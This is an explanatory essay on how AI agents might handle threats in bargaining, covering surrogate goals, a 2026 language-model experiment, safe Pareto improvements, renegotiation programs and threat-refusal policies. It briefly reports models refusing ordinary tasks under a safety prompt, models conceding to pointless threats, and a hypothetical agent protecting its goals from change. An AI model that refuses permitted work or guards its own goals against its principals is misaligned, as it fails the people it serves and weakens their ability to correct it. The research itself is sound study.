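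They compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal. The simplest was a prompt that explained the idea, told the model to treat $1,000 of burnt money like $1,000 spent on harming its user, and gave examples of which threats counted. Another was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. In the most successful version of fine-tuning, the researchers recorded a model's own answers to the ordinary threats and trained it to give those answers to the threats to burn money. The answers never mentioned burning money, so a model might learn to answer a threat to burn banknotes with reasoning about rumours. The researchers had thought this mismatch might confuse the model, but the method worked surprisingly well, and better than training on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

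The three-step method uses three separate requests to a model. In the first, the model checks whether someone in the text threatens to burn their own money. If so, in the second, the model rewrites the text, replacing that threat with the ordinary one. In the third, the model receives the rewritten text, with no mention of surrogate goals, and chooses what to do. The fourth method is the same, except that a fine-tuned model does the rewriting.

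Separating the requests deals with the temptation that Bob felt in the worked example. A model that can identify a surrogate threat can also infer that its user will not be harmed, so it may be less likely to give in. In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only a threat to spread rumours. If the first two steps work perfectly, it will respond as it would to the ordinary threat.

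### Results and side effects

The main measure compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the surrogate threat afterwards. With only twenty answers, chance could easily make these rates differ by 10 or 15 percentage points even if the model really gave in half the time in both cases. The researchers therefore squared the differences and subtracted the amount that chance would add on average. The corrected figure can be slightly negative when there is little or no real difference. A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

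Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step method, and the simple prompt did much worse. This order held across the language models the researchers tried. But they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats for the three-step method. That combination produced usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios, which makes it hard to compare the two best methods on the same model. There is better evidence that both outperform the simple prompt.

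A surrogate goal should change nothing else about an agent. Fine-tuning and the three-step method did not detectably change how models responded to ordinary threats, but the simple prompt did. The two better methods also generally did well on pointless threats, so the models had not simply learned to give in to every threat. The simple prompt's results on pointless threats varied between models.

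The researchers then tried 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In 950 of them the fire would be an accident, and in the other 266 somebody meant to burn the money, often as performance art. An agent that took its surrogate goal too literally might waste Bob's money campaigning against such artists.

Under the three-step method, the models' choices in these scenarios shifted by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. With the simple prompt, the shift was a little over 5 points when the model could reason before answering and more than 10 when it could not, which the researchers thought would usually be unacceptable. The fine-tuned models shifted by about 9 points. Fine-tuning gave the best match on threats to burn money, but the researchers favour the three-step method overall because it interfered less with ordinary decisions.

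They also checked whether the changes made the models less capable. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With the simple prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored considerably lower on these tests, apparently because it refused to answer more often, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. The prompt also lowered some models' scores on a test of truthfulness. None of the methods did much to change which statements about personality and ambitions (such as a desire for power) the models agreed with, but the simple prompt made GPT-4 refuse to answer far more often.

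The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Newer models may well refuse less and follow complicated instructions better, so the simple prompt might work better today. The three-step method relies on the model not knowing that the threat has been rewritten, and newer models may be more likely to notice. An agent that remembers its earlier dealings with Alice, for example, could work it out.

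### What the experiment leaves out

Nobody in the experiment plays Alice. The threats are fixed text, whereas a real threatener could try many versions and choose the one that worked best. Even an average difference of 3 percentage points would matter in the worked example. If the agent gave in to the substitute 67% of the time instead of 70%, Alice would expect to earn $20.60 from it, and she would prefer the advertisements unless burning money cost her less than about $84. She could also look for situations where the difference was larger than average. If she found some where the agent gave in too readily to threats to burn money, she could extort more from Bob than before.

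Alice could also try persuasion. The researchers' scenarios include options to make the threatener subtle or aggressive, and to have the threatener argue that burning money should matter to the target, but their reported results do not use these options. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future studies could directly measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. This would be a better test, because Alice's choice depends on what each threat earns her.

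The experiment also allows only two responses, giving in and refusing. Bob's agent might answer the advertisements with a campaign to repair his reputation, but it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt banknotes would be. Third parties may also react differently to the two threats. Advertisements attacking Bob might alarm his bank, which could then press him to settle with Alice, but the bank would not care if she burned her own money. In such cases the two threats no longer exert the same pressure, and researchers may not be able to say what the agent should do.

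The researchers also did not test whether an outsider would believe in the surrogate goal. They ran the models themselves, so they could see how the models behaved. In the three-step method, the surrogate goal exists largely in the program that passes text from one request to the next. Alice would need evidence that Bob uses this program and will keep it on after she threatens to burn her money, even though he would then have every reason to switch it off. A goal trained into the model might be harder to remove at short notice, but Bob could still replace the model.

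### Difficulties in designing the goal

Baumann anticipated several of these problems in a 2017 essay and raised others that the experiment does not address. One is that Alice might threaten both goals at once. If Bob wanted to stay alive and gave his agent the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat would target both. Even when the goals are unrelated, a threatener who wants to make the largest possible threat may add the original harm to the substitute. Making the agent care more about the surrogate goal would not prevent this. Baumann suggests choosing a harm that can grow without limit, so that a threatener who wants to make a bigger threat can build a bigger platinum sphere instead. Similarly, Alice can threaten to burn more money, up to the amount she owns.

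The surrogate goal should also have little effect on the agent's behaviour when nobody is making threats. Baumann's platinum sphere is so rare that the agent would hardly ever encounter one. He considers it more elegant to have the agent object to the sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat. The three-step method works in much the same way, because its first step is to check for coercion, so it doesn't apply to other fires. But the agent then has to recognise threats reliably, which Baumann thought might be a critical problem for this kind of safety research.

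Keeping the two threats equally attractive as circumstances change is even harder. A platinum sphere might become cheap to make if mining improved, or expensive if other industries used up the metal. Some threateners could also make one more easily than others. Because death threats are illegal and threats to make spheres are not, extortionists would find the substitute more attractive. Baumann proposes replacing the single surrogate goal with a rule that chooses a suitable one for each situation.

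The 2026 experiment used a prompt with a simple rule of this kind, under which models judge a threat to burn money by the harm that the same sum could have done to the user. This keeps the financial costs equal even if prices change. It does not cover other risks to Alice, such as Bob suing her over the advertisements or her customers thinking less of her for running them.

When many agents have surrogate goals, their choices affect one another. Baumann imagines a woman whose relatives also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals puts pressure on only one person, so the threatener may prefer the death threat. If people with different interests all adopt the same surrogate goal, some may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else.

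Ideally, people's surrogate goals would be as similar to each other as their original goals are. Baumann does not know how people could coordinate on this, because the choice of surrogate is so arbitrary. Individuals might also gain by departing from the arrangement, either by picking an unusual surrogate goal to attract fewer threats or by sharing a popular one with allies powerful enough to forbid threats against it.

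The last difficulty is keeping the surrogate goal in place. An agent that has come to dread platinum spheres has the same reason to protect that goal from threats as it once had to protect its original goals. It could adopt another surrogate goal to draw threats away from the first, and then another, or it could delete the first one. Yudkowsky concluded that the idea fails, because the agent would not want to keep the goals it had been given. Baumann replies that the agent could commit itself not to change its goals again, or care about keeping them for their own sake. He admits that it is unclear how to do this, and that forbidding all changes might rule out some that the agent needs for other reasons.

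He thinks the problem disappears for an agent that uses updateless decision theory, which means it follows the policy that would have seemed best in advance instead of choosing the best action at each moment. If the best policy is to act as though burnt money mattered, the agent does so without changing its goals. Concession equivalence avoids the problem in a similar way, since it requires only a pattern of responses. But the agent must still keep to that pattern after Alice has made her threat, even though refusing would not harm Bob.

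### What more work could achieve

In the experiment, a team of five used about a hundred scenarios and got commercial language models to treat threats to burn money much like ordinary threats, with few side effects. Their best overall method needed no access to the models' internals. Developers who wanted this behaviour in a simple setting could probably get it with little effort.

Progress has been slower on the conditions that would make the behaviour useful. Baumann wrote in 2017 that the details were surprisingly hard to specify. Other parties will want to know that an AI with a surrogate goal won't bargain harder than it would have without one, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda still leaves open whether showing them the goal and handing all the bargaining over to the AI would be enough to prove this. AI assistants may not settle such questions soon, since the Center has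 found that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

Researchers who study interpretability for other reasons could produce the tools Alice needs to check what an agent cares about, so a specialist in surrogate goals might add little there. But hardly anyone outside this small field has a reason to study how closely two threats must match, or how many agents could coordinate their surrogate goals. An additional researcher could start by having a second AI agent play Alice and choose its own threats, and recording how often it decides to burn the money.

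## Limiting the damage of conflict, and refusing threats outright

A surrogate goal changes what a threat is aimed at. Agents can also agree beforehand to fight less destructively if bargaining fails, which reduces the damage but does nothing to stop threats. Another option is a policy of refusing threats, meant to prevent them by ensuring that nobody gains from making them. This policy doesn't reduce the damage from any threats that come anyway.

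### The same dispute without the armies

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI). *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can send the army to claim the desert, or give up the desert and use the army only to defend existing territory. If both send their armies, they fight a devastating war. A commission could also choose to have no army, and either send the country's leader to claim the desert or make no claim. But an armed neighbour would then invade, so both commissions will arm if their parliaments don't intervene.

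The parliaments do not know whether their commissions will choose war, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its commission not to raise an army, and to choose only between sending the leader and staying at home. It also tells the commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as war. The instructions are public and binding, and each country's apply only if the other country's match.

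| What the countries do | Value with armies | Value the commissions are told to assign without armies | Real value without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland claims it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia claims it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each pair is for Aliceland and the second for Bobbesia. The commissions face the same choice as before under different names, so they should make the same decision. If they would have gone to war, both leaders now turn up in the desert. The commissions regard this as a disaster, but it doesn't harm either country.

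The commissions might each claim the desert a quarter of the time. War would then break out one time in sixteen, and each country would average 0.75. Under the new instructions, each would average 1. The improvement is "safe" because the new instructions leave neither country worse off however the commissions would have decided, so the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities.

Let G be the original game and G′ the game that the representatives are told to play. Π(G) is the outcome they reach when they play G, which nobody can predict for certain. G′ is an SPI on G if uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) with certainty for every player i. Here uᵢ measures the player's actual preferences, which may differ from those the representative is told to pursue. The SPI is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better.

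Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G′ is an SPI on G exactly when every outcome that could occur in G corresponds to outcomes in G′ that are at least as good for everyone. To show that such a correspondence exists, they need two assumptions about the representatives. First, representatives never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and removing such options does not affect how they play. Second, once those options are removed, representatives play games with the same payoff structure in the same way.

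Both assumptions are mild for a commission that makes one decision, but less safe for powerful AI systems. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the first generally fails if representatives can make further commitments of their own, and much of the worry about AI threats presupposes that AI systems can. The second requires a commission to fear a meeting of two leaders as much as a war. A representative that secretly cared about the real consequences would have good reason to claim the desert more often.

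### How often such improvements exist

In many disputes, there is no harmless substitute for the fight. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 350,000 two-player games with random payoffs and three to nine options per player. Only about 6% of them had the kind of SPI in the desert story.

They also tested "token games", in which the players commit in advance to act on the result of choosing between symbols, for example by writing them on paper. This gives the players more freedom, because they can link each combination of symbols to any mixture of real outcomes. Token games produced SPIs in 9% of cases, and in 46% if the players could also commit to paying each other. However, 71% of the SPIs with payments could benefit only one player. The other would be no worse off, but would have little reason to put effort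 into the arrangement.

These percentages do not show how often SPIs would help against threats. In many random games, the players have little to fight about, whereas a carried-out threat is by definition bad for both sides. The experiment also let players transfer value without loss or limit, which rival AI systems might be unable to do.

A more unusual scheme has the players sell a contract to an outsider. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version of Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs add up to 6 unless they crash, in which case they add up to −18. The drivers replace the real game with a token game, in which they choose symbols for swerving or driving straight on, and the contract pays the outsider 24 if both choose straight on. They don't crash if that happens, but paying the 24 leaves them as badly off as a crash would. They therefore have the same reasons as before to swerve, and they can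 share the proceeds of the sale. If each would drive straight on one time in six, the contract is worth two thirds of a point, and selling it at that price raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

The buyer profits if the drivers clash, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld have to assume that the buyer cannot influence how the drivers play. That would be a bold assumption if the players were powerful AI systems and the contract were very valuable.

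### Falling back to a lesser fight

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) illustrates another kind of SPI, renegotiation, with two AI agents negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. Agent A demands that half of the successor's values be its own, while Agent B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

If both use renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But each program also contains a proposal that, if they fail to agree, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. The proposals match, so both agents follow them. If either agent had submitted an ordinary program, the other would have acted as it originally intended, and B would have kept its device.

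The fallback in this example is still a fight, but agents could choose something gentler, such as a lottery that awards a disputed territory to each side with the probability that it would have won the war. With either fallback, the agents bargain as hard as before, and only the consequences of failure change. They also don't need to agree on what division is fair, which is what Kokotajlo's two AIs went to war over.

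It is less obvious that an agent would want to take part, because B may press its demands harder if it knows that A will accept a fallback. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem in a setting where each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting.

Their example is two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, and the second slot is the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. An assistant confident that the other will yield may insist on its principal's favourite slot. If both insist, no meeting takes place. With renegotiation, they could agree on the third slot instead.

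DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by turning its program into a renegotiation program. If the other program does not renegotiate, or proposes a different fallback, the player's program acts as the original would have. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as they would have without renegotiation.

They also prove that players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee a minimum payoff. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning those where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. In the meeting example, it is 1 for each principal, which is what a principal would get by accepting the other's favourite slot. No player therefore ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully.

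To reach this minimum, each program lists the fallbacks it would accept, and the list can depend on the other player's program. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. A player can safely add fallbacks that leave the opponent no better off than the clash would have, or than the opponent's own minimum would, because the opponent then gains nothing by holding out for them. Adding more generous fallbacks could tempt the opponent to reject outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players therefore cannot always count on more than the minimum.

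### What the guarantee would mean for Bob

The guarantee limits the waste from conflict, but it gives much less protection against extortion. In the earlier example, leaving the market costs Bob $1,000 and earns Alice $1,000, while the advertisements cost her $100 and him $1,500. Among the efficient outcomes, the worst for Bob is that he leaves the market, and the worst for Alice is that nothing changes. A fallback that gives both of them their minimum might have Bob leave and someone other than Alice take his place.

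If the agent refuses Alice's demand, this fallback saves Bob $500 and Alice $100 compared with the advertisements. But Bob still loses as much as if he had given in.

The fallback also removes Alice's risk in making the threat, so any chance of success is enough to make it worthwhile. Without the fallback, the agent would have to give in more than one time in eleven. Renegotiation leaves both sides better off if their demands stay the same, but it could encourage Alice to make a demand she would not otherwise have made. CLR recognises that agents could demand more if they expect conflict to be less damaging, and it is studying conditions on their demands that would prevent this.

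### The assumptions behind the guarantee

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs at the same time, and can read each other's programs exactly, including how a program would have responded to a different opponent. They also assume that players who expect to do equally well with or without renegotiation will choose to renegotiate.

The most important assumption is that each player is certain others will not treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding the safe fallbacks to its list. CLR defends this by imagining that A offers a fallback only to agents that do not bargain harder against renegotiators. An agent that did bargain harder would lose the fallback that had made doing so seem an acceptable risk.

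CLR also describes two objections. The first is that an agent might ignore the details of A's program and bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs at all, perhaps because it fears that agents who study their opponents closely are easier to exploit. The second is that the published algorithm offers its fallback without requiring restraint in return, so an aggressive opponent has little to lose. CLR thinks a conditional offer would solve the second problem, but has not yet confirmed this formally.

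The assumption that agents choose at the same time may matter less. CLR says its researchers found, in unpublished work, that the central argument does not seem to depend on it, although they still need to check. The theory's omission of private information is a larger gap, since private information is one of the main reasons rational agents fight. DiGiovanni and colleagues do not cover it in their proofs, but they expect that others could extend their approach to include it.

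### Choosing between rival improvements

Agents that all want an SPI may still disagree about which one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an option to the desert story, under which Aliceland peacefully takes the desert whenever both leaders claim it. Aliceland prefers this arrangement, and Bobbesia prefers the original one. If each insists on its favourite, neither arrangement takes effect and war is possible again.

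Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever SPI the other demands, as long as nobody could safely improve it further. In disputes like this one, every such SPI avoids war, so even the more accommodating country benefits. This is a good answer when war is much worse than either peaceful arrangement, but it is less persuasive when the rival SPIs differ by almost as much as the original demands did. The minimum payoff that DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee is another partial answer, since players can reach it without first agreeing on a particular SPI.

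Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much was at stake when players chose between SPIs, using random games in which both players could gain but preferred different SPIs. With token games and payments, a player received on average only 9% of its largest possible gain under the other player's favourite SPI, and 62% under a compromise based on the Nash bargaining solution. With the original kind of SPI, the figures were 46% and 82%, and such disagreements were very rare. Payments make SPIs available in many more games, but they give the players more to divide. Real negotiations would probably be harder, because Sauerberg and Oesterheld assumed that each player knew how much every SPI was worth to the others.

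### The justification gap

Another weakness is what Oesterheld calls a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. An SPI of the original kind is better for everyone than a default in which representatives play the real game as well as they can, but that does not show that it is better than everything else a player could do.

Aliceland's parliament, for example, could order its commission to send the army whatever happens and make sure that Bobbesia finds out. If Bobbesia then yields, Aliceland gets 2, the most it can get from the arrangement in the table. The proof that the new instructions improve on the default does not show that they improve on this order, so a parliament considering the order would need some other reason to choose the SPI.

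One response is to look for an SPI that improves on any strategy, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do, so that it no longer matters which strategy counts as the default. Their renegotiation programs can add a fallback to any program, including one that sends the army whatever happens. But the argument then depends on their assumptions about punishment and about what players can verify.

Oesterheld also discusses splitting the decision into stages. Bob would first give his agent a surrogate goal and leave all later bargaining commitments to the agent, which would by then care about burnt banknotes. This removes the temptation to exploit the surrogate goal, but only if Bob has made no relevant commitments beforehand.

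### Refusing unfair demands

A policy of refusing threats is designed to make them unprofitable, whereas SPIs are not. The simplest version is never to give in to a threat, and to make sure that everyone knows it. Such a policy is hard to keep when someone makes a threat anyway. If Alice has irrevocably committed herself to carrying out her threat, Bob's agent will lose $1,000 by giving in or $1,500 by refusing. It must still refuse, because if others expected it to make exceptions, they would have a reason to seek them.

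Ordinary bargaining needs a more flexible policy, because both sides may have reasonable claims but disagree about their size. An agent that rejects every offer below what it considers fair will end up in conflict with anyone who has a slightly different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule under which the agent sometimes accepts an unfair offer, but not often enough for the other side to gain by making it.

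The rule is easiest to see in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a way to divide a pie of 10, and a responder either accepts or leaves both of them with nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair and always accepts an offer of 5. If the proposer offers 4, hoping to keep 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, the amount a fair offer would bring. In general, if the proposer would keep an amount k that is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/k.

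| Offer | Proposer would keep | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 83% | just under 5 | about 3.3 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 71% | just under 5 | about 2.1 |
| 2 | 8 | just under 63% | just under 5 | about 1.3 |
| 0 | 10 | just under 50% | just under 5 | 0 |

When offered 4, the responder would get more by always accepting than by following this policy, which gives it 3.3 on average. The policy benefits the responder by influencing what the proposer decides to offer, so it works only if the proposer knows about the policy and believes the responder will follow it. Otherwise, the responder gets less and gains nothing in return.

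The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreement. A proposer who baked most of the pie may sincerely believe that a 6 to 4 split is fair. Its offer still succeeds about five times out of six, and the two sides together lose an average of about 1.7 out of 10. If the responder rejected all offers below 5, neither side would ever get anything. But the low average loss is less reassuring when the stake is peace between two powerful AI systems, because a small disagreement about fairness would then mean a 17% chance of war.

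In pure extortion, the threatener's fair share of the gains is nothing, so the agent has to give in so rarely that the threatener can expect no profit. If Alice stands to gain $1,000 and carrying out the threat would cost her $100, the agent must give in less than one time in eleven. If carrying it out would cost her only $1, the limit is one time in 1,001. As threats become cheaper to carry out, the rule approaches refusing every time.

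### A standard of fairness that ignores threats

A rule for rejecting unfair offers needs a definition of fairness, and some well-known definitions reward threats. The "coco value", proposed by the game theorists Adam and Ehud Kalai, gives each side half of the most they could achieve together, then adjusts the shares according to how each would fare in a contest to come out ahead of the other. Suppose the advertisements would cost Alice $100 and Bob $300, and otherwise neither would gain or lose anything. Running them would leave Alice $200 ahead of Bob. The coco value awards her half of that lead, so Bob has to pay her $100 not to run them, even though she contributes nothing except the ability to hurt him.

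In 2022 a researcher writing under the name Diffractor proposed the ROSE value as a threat-resistant alternative. It aims to divide gains so that nobody can increase their share by threatening to do harm at their own expense. Under a standard that achieves this, Alice gets nothing for leaving Bob alone, but she could still be paid for something he wanted, such as a share in a joint project. An agent following the ultimatum rule could use this standard to decide what share to regard as fair.

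Even with better definitions, the parties still need to agree. Someone who is good at hurting others does better under the coco value than under a threat-resistant standard, so they have a reason to call the coco value fair. The parties may also disagree about the facts that go into the calculation, such as whether Alice would have run the advertisements anyway. The ultimatum rule reduces the damage from such disagreements, but each one still brings some chance that someone will carry out a threat.

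### Evidence from ransom policies

Governments have tried refusing to make concessions to human kidnappers. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers* (2016), Brandt, George and Sandler compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They used a statistical model to detect changes in the rate of kidnappings. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

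The results fit the theory that paying one threatener encourages others. But nobody assigned concessions to countries at random. A kidnapping group that grows stronger may take more hostages and extract more ransoms, which would make concessions look more harmful than they are. Governments also have reasons to hide payments, so researchers may misjudge who paid.

Refusing to pay a ransom can be terrible for the people already held. In 2014 Islamic State released French and Spanish hostages, reportedly in return for ransoms, and killed several American and British hostages, whose governments refuse to pay. A policy of refusal may protect future victims, but the hostages who suffer for it seldom had a say in it.

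Some of this carries over to AI. An agent that gives in gives others evidence that threatening it works, and a principal's wish to avoid immediate harm makes any policy of refusal harder to keep. But refusal may be less effective against kidnappers than it would be for AI systems. Kidnappers may not know a victim's nationality when they choose a target, and a family or employer may pay even if the government does not. An AI system, by contrast, might be able to prove its policy to a particular threatener in advance.

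However, kidnappers can learn from hundreds of cases and a government can build a reputation over decades, but two powerful AI systems might have only one confrontation that matters. If their commitments are irrevocable, a threatener that misjudges its target cannot correct the mistake, and there may be no later victims for the refusal to protect. The kidnapping evidence is therefore better support for the claim that concessions encourage threats than for relying on refusal in a single confrontation with enormous stakes.

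### What each remedy asks of the other side

Renegotiation requires the most from the other side, which has to run a suitable program, let others inspect it and accept an overlapping set of fallbacks. The instructions in the desert story also require both countries to take part. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that some games have unilateral SPIs, for which only one player has to change its representative's instructions. Bob can likewise adopt a surrogate goal alone, provided Alice believes he has it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a less demanding approach, in which SPIs are based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

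A policy of refusing threats needs no cooperation, but it works only if the threatener believes, before committing to a threat, that the target will refuse. Because the policy leaves the threatener worse off, the threatener has a reason to commit early, avoid learning about the policy, or test whether the target will stick to it.

The remedies also differ in what happens when the other side does not respond as hoped. A renegotiation program then acts as it would have without renegotiation, so the attempt leaves its user no worse off under the assumptions that DiGiovanni and colleagues make. Bob is likewise no worse off if Alice does not believe in his surrogate goal. But if she does not believe in his policy of refusal, the advertisements run, and he suffers harm he could have avoided by giving in.

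Bob could reduce this risk by combining refusal with a surrogate goal. His agent might give in only 5% of the time, too rarely for a threat to be profitable, whether Alice threatens to run advertisements or to burn slightly less money than the advertisements would cost. If she wrongly believed that the agent gave in 20% of the time, she would still threaten it, but she would threaten to burn her money because that would be slightly cheaper. The agent would usually refuse, and she would then burn the money without harming Bob's business or reputation.

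## Whether aligned AI would solve the problem by itself

An AI might be able to fill the gaps in these remedies. If people build one that is far more capable than they are and serves their aims, they could ask it how their agents should bargain. It might settle in a week what a handful of researchers have struggled with for a decade. On this view, people who worry about threats should work on alignment and leave the rest to the aligned successor. Timing aside, the argument has four premises:

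- The successor is aligned, so it tries to do what its principal wants.
- It understands bargaining better than today's researchers do.
- It is free to act on that understanding.
- The agents it bargains with respond sensibly.

The successor must also arrive before anyone makes an irreversible mistake, which is a separate question.

Someone who thinks each of the four premises is 90% likely to hold if the others do should put the chance that all four hold at about 66%. But the remaining 34% does not all count in favour of research on threats. If the successor fails because a rival cannot be reasoned with, for example, a better theory of bargaining may not help. The case for this research depends on how likely each premise is to fail and on whether work done today would help if it did.

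### Whether bargaining needs philosophy

In 2021 Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, discussed online whether a competent AI could handle threats. One case was a threat from distant agents that might simulate the target and use the copies as leverage. Shah found it odd to imagine an AI clever enough to work out that such a threat existed but unable to reason about how to respond.

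Dai replied that these are different skills. Whether many simulations of the AI exist is a mathematical and empirical question, and he expected AI to be good at such questions by default. Responding to the threat requires decision theory and moral philosophy. The AI has to decide how much it cares about its simulated copies compared with what the real world would lose if it gave in, whether to make a counter-threat, and whether there are thoughts it should avoid having.

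Shah thought that once an AI had settled which universes it cared about, it could choose a decision theory by calculating which one produces the most value across them. He agreed that moral questions could not be settled this way, but he expected AI to reason about philosophy as well as people do. Deciding whether to care about simulations also seemed far easier to him than finding out who was running them and what they wanted. Dai found this plausible but did not see how anyone could be confident enough of it to stop worrying.

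Shah's calculation is also harder than it sounds, because the value a policy produces depends on how other agents respond, and they are choosing their policies at the same time. Kokotajlo's two AIs could each have done this calculation and still gone to war.

Shah and Dai came closer to agreement about values. Shah had distinguished threats from cases in which an AI does not know what people want, because the target of a threat knows that the threatened outcome is bad. The target's difficulty is discouraging threats without provoking too many threateners into carrying them out. Dai answered that uncertainty about one's own values makes one vulnerable to more threats. For example, if he knew that negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, was wrong, a threat to torture simulated people would not move him. He could use the resources the threatener demanded to create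 enough happy people to compensate. Shah conceded the point and agreed that full knowledge of human values could prevent significant risks that intent alignment alone would not.

In this invented example, a little moral uncertainty changes whether a target gives in to a threat. Suppose a threatener demands resources that could support 1,000 happy lives, and will otherwise make 500 simulated people suffer as intensely as the 1,000 would be happy. A target that weighs happiness and suffering equally refuses, since 1,000 is more than 500. If it instead gives a 20% chance to a view on which suffering counts ten times as much, and averages the two views by probability, the 500 count as 500 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10) = 1,400. The target then gives in, unless it also considers how that will affect later threats.

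Better knowledge of values would protect the target only if the equal weighting were correct. If suffering counts ten times as much, an AI that weights it correctly will treat the threat as a loss of 5,000 and be even easier to extort.

### How much a superintelligence would need to be told

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, argued for deferral on the grounds that a superintelligence will not need humans to tell it the best mathematics of bargaining. Another commenter replied that people used to imagine ideal superintelligences because they had little else to reason about, but can now expect superintelligences to descend from language models such as GPT-4. This commenter said such systems might pick up ways of bargaining in training and apply them without reflection, and expected them to be about as flawed as the US Department of Defense, though in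 different ways.

The reply is right that knowing a theory does not guarantee acting on it. An AI that knows bargaining theory may still open a negotiation out of habit. But an intent-aligned AI has good reason to examine its habits before a very high-stakes decision, and a capable one should be able to correct them.

In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) agrees with sceptics that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without its researchers' help, but denies that this is overwhelmingly likely. AIs or the people supervising them might rule SPIs out by mistake, and ordinary progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. If AIs would use SPIs 90% of the time anyway, research that raised this to 91% would prevent one failure in ten. The value of this depends on how bad the failures are.

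### Tests of current models

There is little evidence so far about how well AI reasons about these subjects. In the first half of 2026, CLR's impression from using current models was that they were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs. CLR also found that models help with some conceptual tasks, and it thinks the number of such tasks may grow quickly. The language models that gave in to pointless threats in the experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues were older than the ones CLR used.

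CLR plans more systematic tests. Some will check whether a model that has read a definition of SPIs can recognise one. Others will look for models that refuse an SPI because they are confused about the other side's incentives, that treat disputed questions as settled, or that make high-stakes commitments without seeking information they had time to find. The researchers intend to start with conversations, then have AI agents negotiate through other agents, and later use simulated environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. A guide for collaborators, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior & reasoning* (2026), suggests how to begin and which responses count as unambiguously bad.

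Even CLR thinks models may clearly fail on only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it does not know how far results from today's models will apply to later ones. A few bad answers from today's models would therefore be weak evidence against leaving the problem to a later AI.

Researchers have better measurements of how models reason about decision theory. Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results, while evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best evidence of good results. They give different answers when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Causal decision theory recommends betrayal, because one copy's choice does not affect the other's. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperation,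 because the other copy will presumably choose the same way.

This problem appears among the multiple-choice questions used in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on whether language models cooperate when they have signs that they are similar. The paper measures similarity by how often two models choose the same answers, which would happen about 34% of the time if both answered at random. Some questions test attitudes, such as whether to cooperate with a copy, and others test capability.

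One capability question is whether a woman should buy and wear a sleep mask to play a game against a demon that predicts her choices. In the usual version of the game, the demon fills a large transparent box with money only if it predicts that she will leave the money in a smaller one. If seeing the money would make her take both boxes, she may do better by not looking. The target of a threat can be in a similar position, since a threatener has less reason to make a commitment that the target will never see.

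Anthropic tested its Claude models in 2026 with questions of this kind, and the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the results in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Claude Mythos came close to a perfect score for working out what the two theories recommend. Almost without exception, the better a model was at applying the theories, the more often it preferred the answers that evidential decision theory favours.

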